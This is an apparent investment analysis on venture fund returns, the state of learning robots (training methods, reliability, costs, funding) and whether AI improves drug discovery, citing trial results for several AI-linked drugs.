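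Andreessen Horowitz's third fund shows that a large fund can earn a very high return. It raised $1 billion in 2012, and by September 2025 its TVPI was 11.3 after fees, or 9.1 including a $540 million fund that invested alongside it. The two had already paid LPs $7 billion, about 4.5 times what they raised. These figures come from McCormick, who has been a paid adviser to part of the firm and considers the fund one of the best large venture funds ever. Chemistry's fund is half the size of Andreessen Horowitz's. But Andreessen Horowitz bought nearly a quarter of Databricks for about $11 million, and the typical AI startup at Series A now costs roughly twice as much as Databricks did.

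Most funds do far worse. Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance* describes a TVPI of 3 as the level that managers and LPs often regard as exemplary. Among funds that began in 2019, Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* gives these values for the end of 2025:

| Position among 2019 funds | TVPI |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 3.01 |
| 75th percentile | 1.9 |
| Median | 1.33 |
| 25th percentile | 1.02 |

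Only about one fund in ten had tripled its investors' money, even counting unrealized gains. Carta's full sample has 2,906 funds that started between 2017 and 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026). The sample covers funds that use Carta's software, so it isn't a random sample of the industry, and it may include few funds comparable to a $500 million one.

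Walker argues against small funds by imagining an LP that puts $25 million into each of 40 funds of $100 million. He estimates that if the LP chooses very well, four funds might triple its money and one might return five times as much as it put in. Those five would pay back $425 million of the $1 billion, and he thinks the LP has only a slim chance of breaking even. That seems too pessimistic, because the other 35 funds would only have to return about 66 cents on the dollar for the LP to break even, and three-quarters of Carta's 2019 funds are worth more than their LPs paid in. His doubts make more sense if he expects much of that paper value to disappear.

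Very little of this value has turned into cash. Someone who put $1 into every fund on AngelList, a platform that hosts more than 1,000 mostly small seed funds, would have had a TVPI of 2.08 at the end of 2025 but a DPI of 0.19. More than 90% of the value was still in unsold shares. Even among Carta's funds from 2017 and 2018, only a small fraction had paid back what their LPs put in, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Shows Steady Rebound in Early 2026*. Two funds can also value the same company differently, and Founder Collective's *The “VC Returns Suck” Narrative (And How We All Spin The Data)* notes that similar paper results can reflect very different valuation methods.

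Paper values have been improving, with the median TVPI rising over the six quarters to March 2026 for every group of funds that started between 2017 and 2024, according to Carta's *VC Fund Performance*. But that may partly reflect the rise in startup prices. The funds that started in 2021, when prices were last this high, are a warning for Chemistry. Their median TVPI was only 1.12 in July 2026, according to AngelList's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026). AngelList had earlier raised the possibility that they would become the first group since 2000 to lose money for the typical LP.

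LPs also care how long a return takes. A fund that triples their money in an average of eight years earns them 14.7% a year. That would be a strong result, because on paper the 75th percentile of Carta's funds rarely earns more than 15.5%, and PitchBook and NVCA put the median for North American funds started since 2019 in single digits. If tripling takes twelve years, the return falls to 9.6% a year. To earn 14.7% a year over twelve years, Chemistry would have to return 5.2 times its LPs' money, which at a 10% stake means about $31 billion of exits instead of $17.5 billion.

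## Whether robots that learn can do paid work

Robots that learn already pack orders, fold laundry and load trucks for paying customers, though people still take over some of them remotely when they get stuck. Chemistry's fund has until about 2036 to sell its shares, so any robots its companies make have to become reliable and cheap well before then. Most of the new robotics startups depend on a kind of AI that is only about three years old and has improved quickly.

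### How engineers build and train a robot model

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current enthusiasm for robotics to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google's researchers took a model that could already interpret images and text and trained it to produce robot actions directly. This approach needs less robot data, which is scarce, because a model that has seen thousands of pictures of spoons doesn't need a robot demonstration for every kind of spoon.

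Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is a good example of the current design. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is tiny compared with the leading chatbots. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, built most of it from Gemma, a small Google model that handles images and text. They added an "action expert" of 860 million parameters that produces the movements. Given a general instruction, the system can work like this:

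1. A planning model turns the instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", into a small next step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should show when that step is complete.
3. The main model combines the step and the drawing with recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and predicts a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, then the model predicts again from new images.

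Engineers first train the model to imitate. They choose its parameters $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right],$$

where $a$ is the recorded movements over the next $H$ time steps, $o$ is what the robot's sensors recently recorded, and $C$ is the instruction and any other context. In other words, they adjust the model until it gives the movements in the recordings as high a probability as possible. There are often several good ways to do something, such as grasping a mug from the left or the right, and the average of the two might miss the mug. The action expert avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step into one complete movement.

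Some of the recordings come from teleoperation, but that is slow, so companies also record people at work. Generalist AI, another startup, gives people cheap wearable devices that record what their hands do in homes, warehouses and factories. Genesis AI uses gloves that match its robot's hands, and more than 100 workers around the world wear them, according to Dina (2026), in *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*. The company also tests its model on millions of scenarios in its simulator.

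Many recordings show slow or clumsy work. Ai and colleagues kept those, including failures, but labeled each with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask the model for fast, high-quality movements without mistakes. In a laundry test, models trained without the labels could get worse when the team added lower-quality recordings, while models trained with them kept improving.

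Imitation doesn't teach a robot to recover from problems that nobody demonstrated, so Physical Intelligence also has its robots practice. *π\*0.6* (2025) explains the company's method, Recap, which is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from success and failure. After the model has learned a task from demonstrations, the robot attempts it hundreds of times. An operator watches some attempts and takes over to correct serious mistakes, and people judge which attempts succeeded.

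A second, smaller network then learns to estimate how much longer the robot needs to finish. Suppose it estimates 12 seconds before a one-second movement and 9 seconds after it. The expected time left was 11 seconds, so the movement saved two seconds and the training program marks it as better than expected. Engineers retrain the main model on all the attempts with these marks attached, then instruct it to produce only better-than-expected movements. The model can therefore learn from bad attempts without copying them. People still have to put the shirts back in the basket and judge the results.

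Physical Intelligence has since developed a quicker version for one difficult part of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. It needs only hours or even minutes of practice.

### What the experiments found

The Recap experiments used two robot arms with simple two-fingered grippers and three cameras. In one task, the robot had 200 seconds to grind coffee, press it down, lock the holder into a professional espresso machine, bring over a cup and serve a double shot. Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It did the same for a laundry task that included difficult items such as button-up shirts. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on everything except that laundry task. According to the conference version, Amin (2026), robots also folded laundry for hours in real homes.

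The table compares these results with later ones from Physical Intelligence and Generalist.

| Model | Task | Practice or data for that task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π\*0.6, November 2025 | Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts | Over 90% |
| π\*0.6 | Folding a cardboard box | Two rounds of 960 attempts, some with human help | About 90% |
| π\*0.6 | Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts | 97% |
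| GEN-1, April 2026 | Folding boxes, packing phones, servicing robot vacuums | About 1 hour of robot data for each | 99% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Folding shirts on a type of robot with no laundry training | None on that robot | 80% |
| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Ten short tasks, such as opening a jar | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | The same ten tasks | 5 minutes of demonstrations | 83% |

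The box tests aren't directly comparable. Physical Intelligence's robot also had to label the box and stack it in a crate, and most of its failures came from running out of time.

#### More data

The clearest evidence that broad training helps comes from Generalist AI, which compared three models on the tasks with boxes, phones and vacuums. A model with no earlier training succeeded 19% of the time on average. GEN-0, released five months before GEN-1, averaged 64%, and GEN-1 averaged 99%. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. Generalist had improved its training methods as well as its data, so the gains can't be credited to data alone. But Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* had already reported that success rates rose with the amount of earlier training when each model got the same 5.6 hours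 of data for the new task.

In 2025, researchers at the Toyota Research Institute, who have no stake in either startup, reached a similar but more modest conclusion after about 1,800 trials on real robots. Models with broad earlier training needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task as models trained from scratch.

GEN-1 learned from more than 500,000 hours of recordings, or about 57 years. Ken Goldberg put the gap between robot data and the data behind chatbots at 100,000 years, more than a thousand times as long, so a robot can evidently master some simple jobs long before anyone closes the gap. Closing it may also be more feasible than it sounds. If companies paid people $10 an hour to wear recording devices for 100,000 years' worth of hours, about 877 million, the wages would come to $8.8 billion, less than investors put into humanoid robots in the first eleven months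 of 2026. This assumes that an hour of someone's hand movements is as useful as an hour of robot data, which is probably too generous for most robots.

The variety of the data matters too. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a fifth at random. Companies that record the same few jobs for years may therefore gain less than expected from the amount of data they have.

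#### Unfamiliar settings

General-purpose robots have to work in places and on tasks they weren't trained for. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, and it followed instructions far better than the company's earlier models. Overall, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

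The shirt-folding result in the table is the most impressive of these. The model learned to fold shirts with small, light arms, then succeeded 80% of the time with larger, heavier ones. It used a straight-down grip that suited the bigger arms instead of the tilted one in its training data. Ten experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried folding shirts with the larger arms.

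For longer new tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person first had to talk the robot through each step. Ai and colleagues then used those instructions to train the planning model, which could direct the robot about as well as the person had. BusinessGhana quotes one of the researchers as saying that an early air-fryer test succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after half an hour of rewriting the instructions. Rewording instructions can therefore improve a robot's performance quickly, but a customer would have to find the right words.

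The researchers say they can't be certain which tasks are new, because similar movements may appear in such a large dataset. That uncertainty matters more to scientists than to customers, who only need the robot to do the job.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes another way to teach a new job: showing the model one recording of the task, which it copies immediately. It succeeded 59% of the time, which is too low to be useful in a factory, but is a starting point that took only seconds to reach. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, GEN-1.5 also used a dustpan to scoop the block up, which nobody had shown it how to do.

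#### Touch

The Recap robots folded clothes and made coffee while recording only images and the positions of their joints and grippers. So touch sensors aren't necessary for a fairly wide range of useful work, though Brooks argued that robots need a sense of touch to become dexterous. The robots probably got some indirect information about contact, since a gripper that closes on a cup stops sooner than one that closes on air.

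Results on more delicate tasks support Brooks. Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026) describes a model that cooks, plays the piano and solves a Rubik's cube with jointed hands. According to eWeek's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs*, the model succeeded at most cooking steps 90% to 95% of the time during filming, but only 50% to 60% of the time at cracking an egg with one hand or moving chopped tomato with a knife. Genesis AI seems to agree with Brooks about the remedy, since it says its recording gloves have a touch-sensitive electronic skin. i-SCOOP reports that the company has more than 200,000 hours of glove recordings and video. No published comparison shows how much the touch data improves the robot.

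### Why reliability decides

A 99% success rate sounds almost perfect, but small error rates add up over a long job. If a task has 100 steps and the robot completes each one 99% of the time, the chance that it completes them all is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

At a 99.9% success rate per step, the chance of completing the job successfully is about 90%. The first robot would ruin nearly two of every three jobs, and the second about one in ten.

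This assumes that a single mistake ruins the job. A robot that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right. Recovery may therefore be easier to improve than accuracy, and the improvising in Generalist's tests could be worth money for the same reason. When someone knocked a washer out of place, GEN-1 put it down and picked it up again or used its other hand. Generalist warns that a robot that improvises may also do something the customer doesn't want.

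Showing that a robot is very reliable takes many trials. If it succeeds $n$ times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help, so its true failure rate could be as high as 3.5%. A run of more than 200 boxes lowers the limit to about 1.5%, and a run of 1,800 blocks lowers it to 0.17%. These limits are too low if Generalist picked its longest runs. Packing blocks is the only one of the three tasks with a success rate clearly above 99%, and it is also the simplest. Generalist says that some tasks it tried don't reach 99%, and that some jobs need a higher rate than that.

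### Robots with paying customers

A customer can tolerate an unreliable robot if someone is ready to help it. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports workplace results supplied by Ultra and Weave, two small companies that use its models. Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses, and one ran for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Ultra said its fleet was earning revenue and growing toward hundreds of installations. Weave's robots fold clothes in laundromats. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for Weave at a dry cleaner and 165 items an hour for Ultra.

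Weave defines autonomy as a share of total working time, and Ultra presumably does too. In an eight-hour shift, Ultra's robot would then need about 17 minutes of human help and Weave's about 38. The timing of that help also matters. Suppose one person looks after ten robots and each gets stuck at random. Two or more would need help at once about 5% of the time at Ultra's rate and 19% at Weave's, and the robots waiting their turn would stand idle.

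When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, people had to step in half as often per load of laundry. This is the data flywheel that Ken Goldberg recommends.

Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, applied a vision-language-action model to the situations in which its machines most often got stuck. Fortune (2026) reported that this roughly halved calls for help with the robots at Brack.Alltron, a large Swiss online retailer. Nomagic added the model to machines that already worked, so it didn't need a general-purpose robot.

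In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). One partner, Actor, had a wheel loader with no operator inside scooping material into a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. Another, Almond, spent four days training its robot to smooth the edges of the robot's own parts. Some users had trouble with network connections, which is a serious weakness when the model runs in a distant data center. Physical Intelligence cautioned that construction, surgery or warehouse work "requires an entire company". If so, there may be room for many startups that buy a general model and learn one trade well. They would need far less money than the makers of the models.

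#### Specialized machines and humanoids

Specialized robots have done far more work so far. Ambi's package sorters and Chef Robotics' food machines have each handled at least 100 million items.

The best-documented humanoid deployments are much smaller. Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of work, or 72 parts an hour. The robots' forearms broke most often. Agility Robotics said the same month that its humanoid, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia. Both robots did one simple, repetitive job, so they gave customers little of the flexibility that is supposed to justify a human shape.

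The specialized machines had a head start and easier tasks. Even so, legs and balance add complexity to a humanoid, which may not need them in a factory with flat floors. Genesis AI left out the legs in Eno, which has two arms on a wheeled base and no head. The company plans to start production and deploy Eno to its first customers by the end of 2026, in factories, logistics companies and laboratories. It plans to expand to hotels and hospitals next, and to homes after that.

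### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's hourly cost depends on its price, how long it lasts, how many hours it works and how much help it needs. For work that a person could do instead, the cost of replacing one hour of that person's work is

$$c = \frac{P/L + M + sH}{H \times u \times v}.$$

Here $P$ is the robot's installed price, $L$ is its life in years, $M$ is the yearly cost of maintenance and $H$ is the number of scheduled hours in a year. $s$ is the cost of remote supervision per scheduled hour, $u$ is the share of scheduled hours in which the robot works, and $v$ is its speed relative to a person's.

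Few suppliers publish these numbers. eWeek lists Eno's price among the things Genesis still has to disclose. The calculation below therefore uses a hypothetical robot that:

- costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year;
- has 4,000 scheduled hours a year, or two shifts a day, and works during 90% of them;
- is as fast as a person;
- shares one remote operator, who costs $30 an hour, with nine other robots.

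Ten robots per operator is plausible at Ultra's level of autonomy. The table shows what happens when one or more assumptions change.

| Case | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|
| As above | $11.67 |
| The robot costs $20,000, with maintenance of $2,000 a year | $5.00 |
| It lasts two years | $20.00 |
| It works one shift a day | $20.00 |
| It is half as fast as a person | $23.33 |
| One operator looks after only two robots | $25.00 |
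| One shift, half speed and two robots per operator | $66.67 |

If a warehouse worker costs an employer $25 an hour, the robot saves a lot of money in the first case, saves none in the sixth, and costs much more than the worker in the last. 1X offered its home humanoid, Neo, for $20,000 in 2025. Cutting a robot's price from $100,000 to that level saves only $6.67 an hour, while needing an operator for every two robots instead of every ten adds $13.33.

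Uncaught mistakes add to the cost. A robot that handles 165 items an hour and gets 1% wrong makes 1.65 mistakes an hour. If each costs $5 to fix, that adds $8.25 an hour, compared with 83 cents at an error rate of 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would therefore save this customer about $7.42 an hour, which is more than an 80% discount on the robot would save.

A robot that costs $11.67 an hour and packs 165 items in that time costs about 7 cents an item. A worker paid $25 an hour would have to pack over 350 similar items an hour to match that. The calculation leaves out software fees, electricity, insurance and workplace setup, which would all add to the robot's cost. But wages usually rise, while the robot should need less help over time, so a robot that barely breaks even in 2026 could be a good purchase in 2030.

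### Funding and failures

Investors are paying as if robots will be much more capable soon. In November 2026, Genesis raised a $500 million Series A at a $3.5 billion valuation, co-led by Khosla Ventures, Premji Invest and Eclipse. Its seed round, 16 months earlier, was $105 million. SoftBank led another $500 million round that month, for Agile Robots, at an $8.5 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation*). Generalist had raised $400 million at $2 billion in June (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Even Humanoid, a newer entrant that wants to put human-shaped robots in factories, raised $152 million at $1.35 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*).

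Some of these valuations have little to do with revenue. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company wanted to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, after raising money at $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Skild AI, which also makes general robot software, reached a valuation of $14 billion in January 2026 and said in September that it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. Its January valuation was up to 140 times that rate, but unlike Physical Intelligence, it has paying customers.

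Chemistry can't buy much at these prices. Its largest planned check, $30 million, would buy less than 1% of Genesis at the November valuation. Even without dilution, Genesis would have to be worth about $58 billion for that stake to return the fund. Companies that supply the model makers are more affordable. Physicl, a Paris startup that generates 3D training data, raised a $10 million seed round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Paris start-up Physicl raises $10M to make training data for physical AI*). Humyn Labs, which works on connecting AI training with real robots, raised $47 million (Dotson, 2026, *Humyn Labs raises $47M to bridge the gap*). Their business is fairly close to that of Datacurve, which the partners already know. But suppliers may face weak demand, since Generalist and Genesis collect their own data and GEN-1.5 needs very little for each new task.

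Companies that made good robots have still failed. Brooks's Rethink Robotics raised about $150 million for Baxter, a factory robot that was safe to stand beside and easy to train. Baxter wasn't precise enough for many factory jobs, sales were disappointing, and the company closed in 2018 when a planned sale of the company fell through. iRobot, which Brooks also cofounded, made a Roomba that worked well enough to sell to tens of millions of people, but cheaper Chinese competitors copied the idea and Amazon dropped its plan to buy the company. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. K-Scale Labs, which took orders for a low-priced humanoid, closed in November 2025 because it couldn't raise the money to manufacture it.

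A robotics investor therefore has to consider competition as well as whether the technology works. iRobot's history should particularly worry optimists, because a robot maker will find it harder to stay ahead of cheaper rivals if general-purpose models become available to everyone, as Physical Intelligence intends.

### Ten years from now

The evidence strongly suggests that specialized robots that learn can do profitable work within the life of the fund. Some already do, and the others need to get moderately better at jobs they can mostly do now. Brooks and Ken Goldberg expected this, so it doesn't settle their disagreement with Shen about general-purpose machines.

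Experiments over the past year have somewhat strengthened Shen's case. In November 2025, the best results came from robots that had practiced one task hundreds of times. By April 2026, a single general model matched them on the same tasks and could fold shirts with unfamiliar robot arms. Lee compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without special training, and notes that useful AI agents took about five more years. On the same timeline, useful robots would arrive in 2028. If they took twice as long, they would arrive in 2033, still in time for Chemistry to sell its stakes.

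That comparison is probably too favorable to robots, because each one needs parts, installation and repairs, and a chatbot's mistakes rarely break anything. A success rate of 60% to 80% on new tasks is also far below the 99.9% that many customers need. By 2036, general-purpose robots seem somewhat more likely than not to be doing a wide range of paid work in factories and warehouses. Humanoids seem less likely than not to be doing most household chores as reliably as a person by then, and Brooks's doubts about hands and safety apply mainly to these household robots.

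Investors in the best-known companies need more than a slight chance of success, because they are paying billions of dollars before most of the revenue exists. A startup that uses someone else's model to do one job well and raises money at ordinary Series A prices could succeed whether Shen or Brooks is right about the rest.

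## Whether AI improves drug discovery

Drug companies that use AI, like robot companies, need data for their models that someone has to collect in the physical world. Shen therefore sees drug discovery as an extension of physical AI, which is a fair description of laboratory work. But drug companies spend most of their time and money on trials in patients, where AI has made much less difference so far.

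### From target to approval

Most drugs work by changing what a particular protein in the body does. Researchers choose a target, which is a protein that seems to drive a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. Chemists make many variations of a promising molecule and test the best ones in cells and animals. If regulators agree, the company tests its drug in people in three phases.

| Stage | Main question | Success rate, 2014–2023 | Where AI acts |
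|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | What should the drug act on, and with what? | Most ideas fail | Suggests targets and designs molecules |
| Cell and animal tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | Most molecules fail | Predicts results, but someone still has to run the tests |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe in a small group of people? | 47.3% | Seems to supply safer molecules |
| Phase 2 | Does it help patients? | 28.0% | No clear improvement yet |
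| Phase 3 | Does it help in a large trial? | 55.0% | Too few drugs to judge |
| Approval | Do regulators accept the evidence? | 91.8% | Little direct effect |

The rates are from Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which covers 10,954 programs, each of them one drug for one disease. Multiplying them gives the chance that a drug entering phase 1 will reach the market:

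$$0.473 \times 0.280 \times 0.550 \times 0.918 = 6.7\%.$$

That is about one in 15, and Norstella, Citeline's parent company, says the figure has fallen in each of its analyses.

Drugs take an average of about 31 months to reach human trials and another 95 months to get through them, according to ASPE, a research office in the US health department. Trials account for 69% of research costs. If AI halved the time before trials, it would save about 15 months out of 126, or 12%. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, may already do better than that. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF* puts the company's average time from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials at 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. Saving that time helps a startup, which has to pay its staff every month, but the drug still has to go through trials, which take longer.

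Trials have recently become slower. Clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. AI can help companies find suitable patients and shorten the gaps between trials, and Formation Bio has raised $600 million to work on this part of the process. But AI can't shorten the time a trial has to follow its patients.

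Better trial designs might save more time than faster discovery. Phases 2 and 3 typically take 6.7 years when a company runs them one after the other, according to *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*. The paper assumes a combined trial would take 37 months, based on one for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. That would save about three and a half years, though a combined trial won't suit every disease.

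AI can also predict which trials will succeed. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that would rank a drug that won approval above one that didn't about 80% of the time. The model relies partly on earlier trial results and the company's history, so it would be less useful for investing in a startup that has neither.

### The model and the wet lab

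A startup that combines a model with a wet lab works in a loop:

1. The model proposes molecules and predicts their properties, such as how tightly each will bind to the target.
2. Chemists or robots make some of them.
3. The lab measures how they actually behave.
4. Engineers add the results, including the failures, to the training data and retrain the model, which then proposes another batch.

The molecules with the best predictions aren't always the best ones to make, because the lab also has to find out where the model is wrong. One common rule is to give each molecule $x$ a score of

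$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted strength, $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty and $\kappa$ is how much the team values learning something new. Suppose one molecule has a predicted strength of 7.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has 6.5 with an uncertainty of 1.0. If $\kappa$ is 1, their scores are 7.2 and 7.5, so the lab makes the second. It will probably be weaker, but it could be much stronger, and either result will teach the model more.

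Making the molecules is the slow part of this loop, and Kevin Weil's Warp Sciences wants to automate it. Its chemists wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves while making variations of a customer's molecule, and the recordings train robots to do the same work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026). Genesis AI trains its robots in much the same way, so Shen's comparison is almost literally true here.

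Warp will have some of the same difficulties as other robot companies. Thick liquids, sensitive chemicals and instruments that drift make lab work hard to automate, and data from one customer's molecules may not help much with another's. Demis Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, the best-funded company in the field, which Alphabet started to design drugs with AI. He told Garfinkle (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*, that he expects the company to automate labs at some point but thinks the steps worth automating need more research.

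Once a drug leaves the lab, its developers get slower and less frequent feedback than robotics engineers do. When a robot drops a shirt, engineers know within seconds that it has failed at its job. A lab test of a drug measures only a substitute for its effect on patients. A molecule can block its target perfectly and still help no one if the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought. The company usually learns this years later, in phase 2 trials, and gets only one result per drug. That is far too little data to retrain a model the way Physical Intelligence retrains its robots after hundreds of attempts.

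Regulators also don't let a company sell an unproven drug and improve it as it goes, whereas a warehouse can try out an unreliable robot right away with someone standing by to help. But patents protect an approved drug much better than they protected iRobot from cheaper versions of the Roomba. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, though trials can use up half of that.

### Three drugs in patients

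Insilico's rentosertib is the best test of AI from start to finish, because AI both chose the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients live an average of three to four years after diagnosis, and current drugs only slow the damage, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, published by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led a trial of rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the molecule, then tested the drug for safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

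The phase 2a trial had 71 patients in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and patients kept taking their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by 98.4 milliliters among those who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group. Side effects included liver problems and diarrhea.

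This trial is weak evidence that rentosertib improves lung function, which would be a major advance. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the 119-milliliter difference. The result also comes from just one of the three groups that took the drug, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, which should provide much better evidence.

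Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has far stronger evidence but is less clearly an AI drug. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics found it with Schrödinger software that relies heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind and also uses some machine learning. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, now owns it. In a phase 3 trial, 36.5% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target. The trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold, reported these figures in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026).

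Takeda's phase 3 results for zasocitinib cover nearly 3,000 patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is giving the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves it, supporters will probably call it the first AI drug to reach the market. Approval would show that computers can help design a better molecule for a target that researchers already know is important. That is commercially valuable, but it doesn't solve the main problem in phase 2, which is choosing the right target.

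The third drug, REC-994, failed. Recursion, an American company, disabled genes in human cells to imitate diseases, added various drugs, and used machine learning on microscope images to see which drugs made the cells look healthy again. REC-994 looked promising for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed. AI had found a possible use for this known compound but had not designed it.

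Recursion tested REC-994 against a placebo in 62 patients for a year. The drug seemed safe, and brain scans showed signs that the higher dose was shrinking the abnormal vessels. But longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. REC-994's early results came from about as many patients as rentosertib's and a much longer trial, so rentosertib's may not hold up either.

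### Success rates and what counts as an AI drug

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* counted 75 AI-discovered drugs that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in phases 1 and 2. Those 67 were about 1% of all drugs in clinical development, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. A tally that circulated in 2026 used looser criteria and counted about 173 programs, including about 94 in phase 1 and 56 in phase 2. Part of the increase is real growth, but companies are probably also describing more of their drugs as AI-derived.

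The best-known success rates are from a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules. ProMarket reports that 80% to 90% of them succeeded in phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically, but about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which the analysts considered ordinary. With so few molecules, the true phase 1 rate could be from about 65% to 95%, and the phase 2 rate is even less certain because fewer molecules had reached that phase.

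A newer analysis by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, found a similar pattern. Its researchers checked that AI had played a part in each program and compared small companies with others of similar size. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that the AI programs had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over the most recent three years, well above the rate for other programs. Their phase 2 rate was about the same as that of the others, and too few had finished phase 3 to compare.

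An equal phase 2 success rate is encouraging, because if AI were only helping weak drugs get through phase 1, more of them should fail in phase 2. The table shows how different success rates would affect a drug's overall chance of approval, using Citeline's figures where no other rate is given.

| Assumption | Chance of approval from the start of phase 1 |
|---|---|
| Industry average | 6.7% |
| Phase 1 success of 75%, as in IQVIA's AI programs | 10.6% |
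| Phase 1 success of 100% | 14.1% |
| Phase 1 success of 85% and phase 2 success of 40% | 17.2% |

The last row is too optimistic. The Boston analysts treat a 40% success rate in phase 2 as ordinary, while Citeline puts the average at 28%, so they seem to measure it differently. The second row is the best estimate for now, which would mean about 60% more approvals from the same number of drugs. Even a perfect phase 1 record would only double the industry's success rate, because most drugs would still fail later. Phase 1 failures also cost the least, so preventing them saves less money than preventing the same number in phase 2 or 3.

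It's unclear how much of the phase 1 advantage is due to AI. According to the cancer review, Bender and colleagues point out that most AI-derived drugs rely on well-understood biology and chemistry, which makes safety problems less likely anyway. A fair test would compare AI-derived drugs with conventional drugs for equally familiar targets. IQVIA matched companies by size, but Roland doesn't mention matching drugs by how familiar their targets were. He says most of the programs used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Fewer used it to find a target, and only a handful used it for both.

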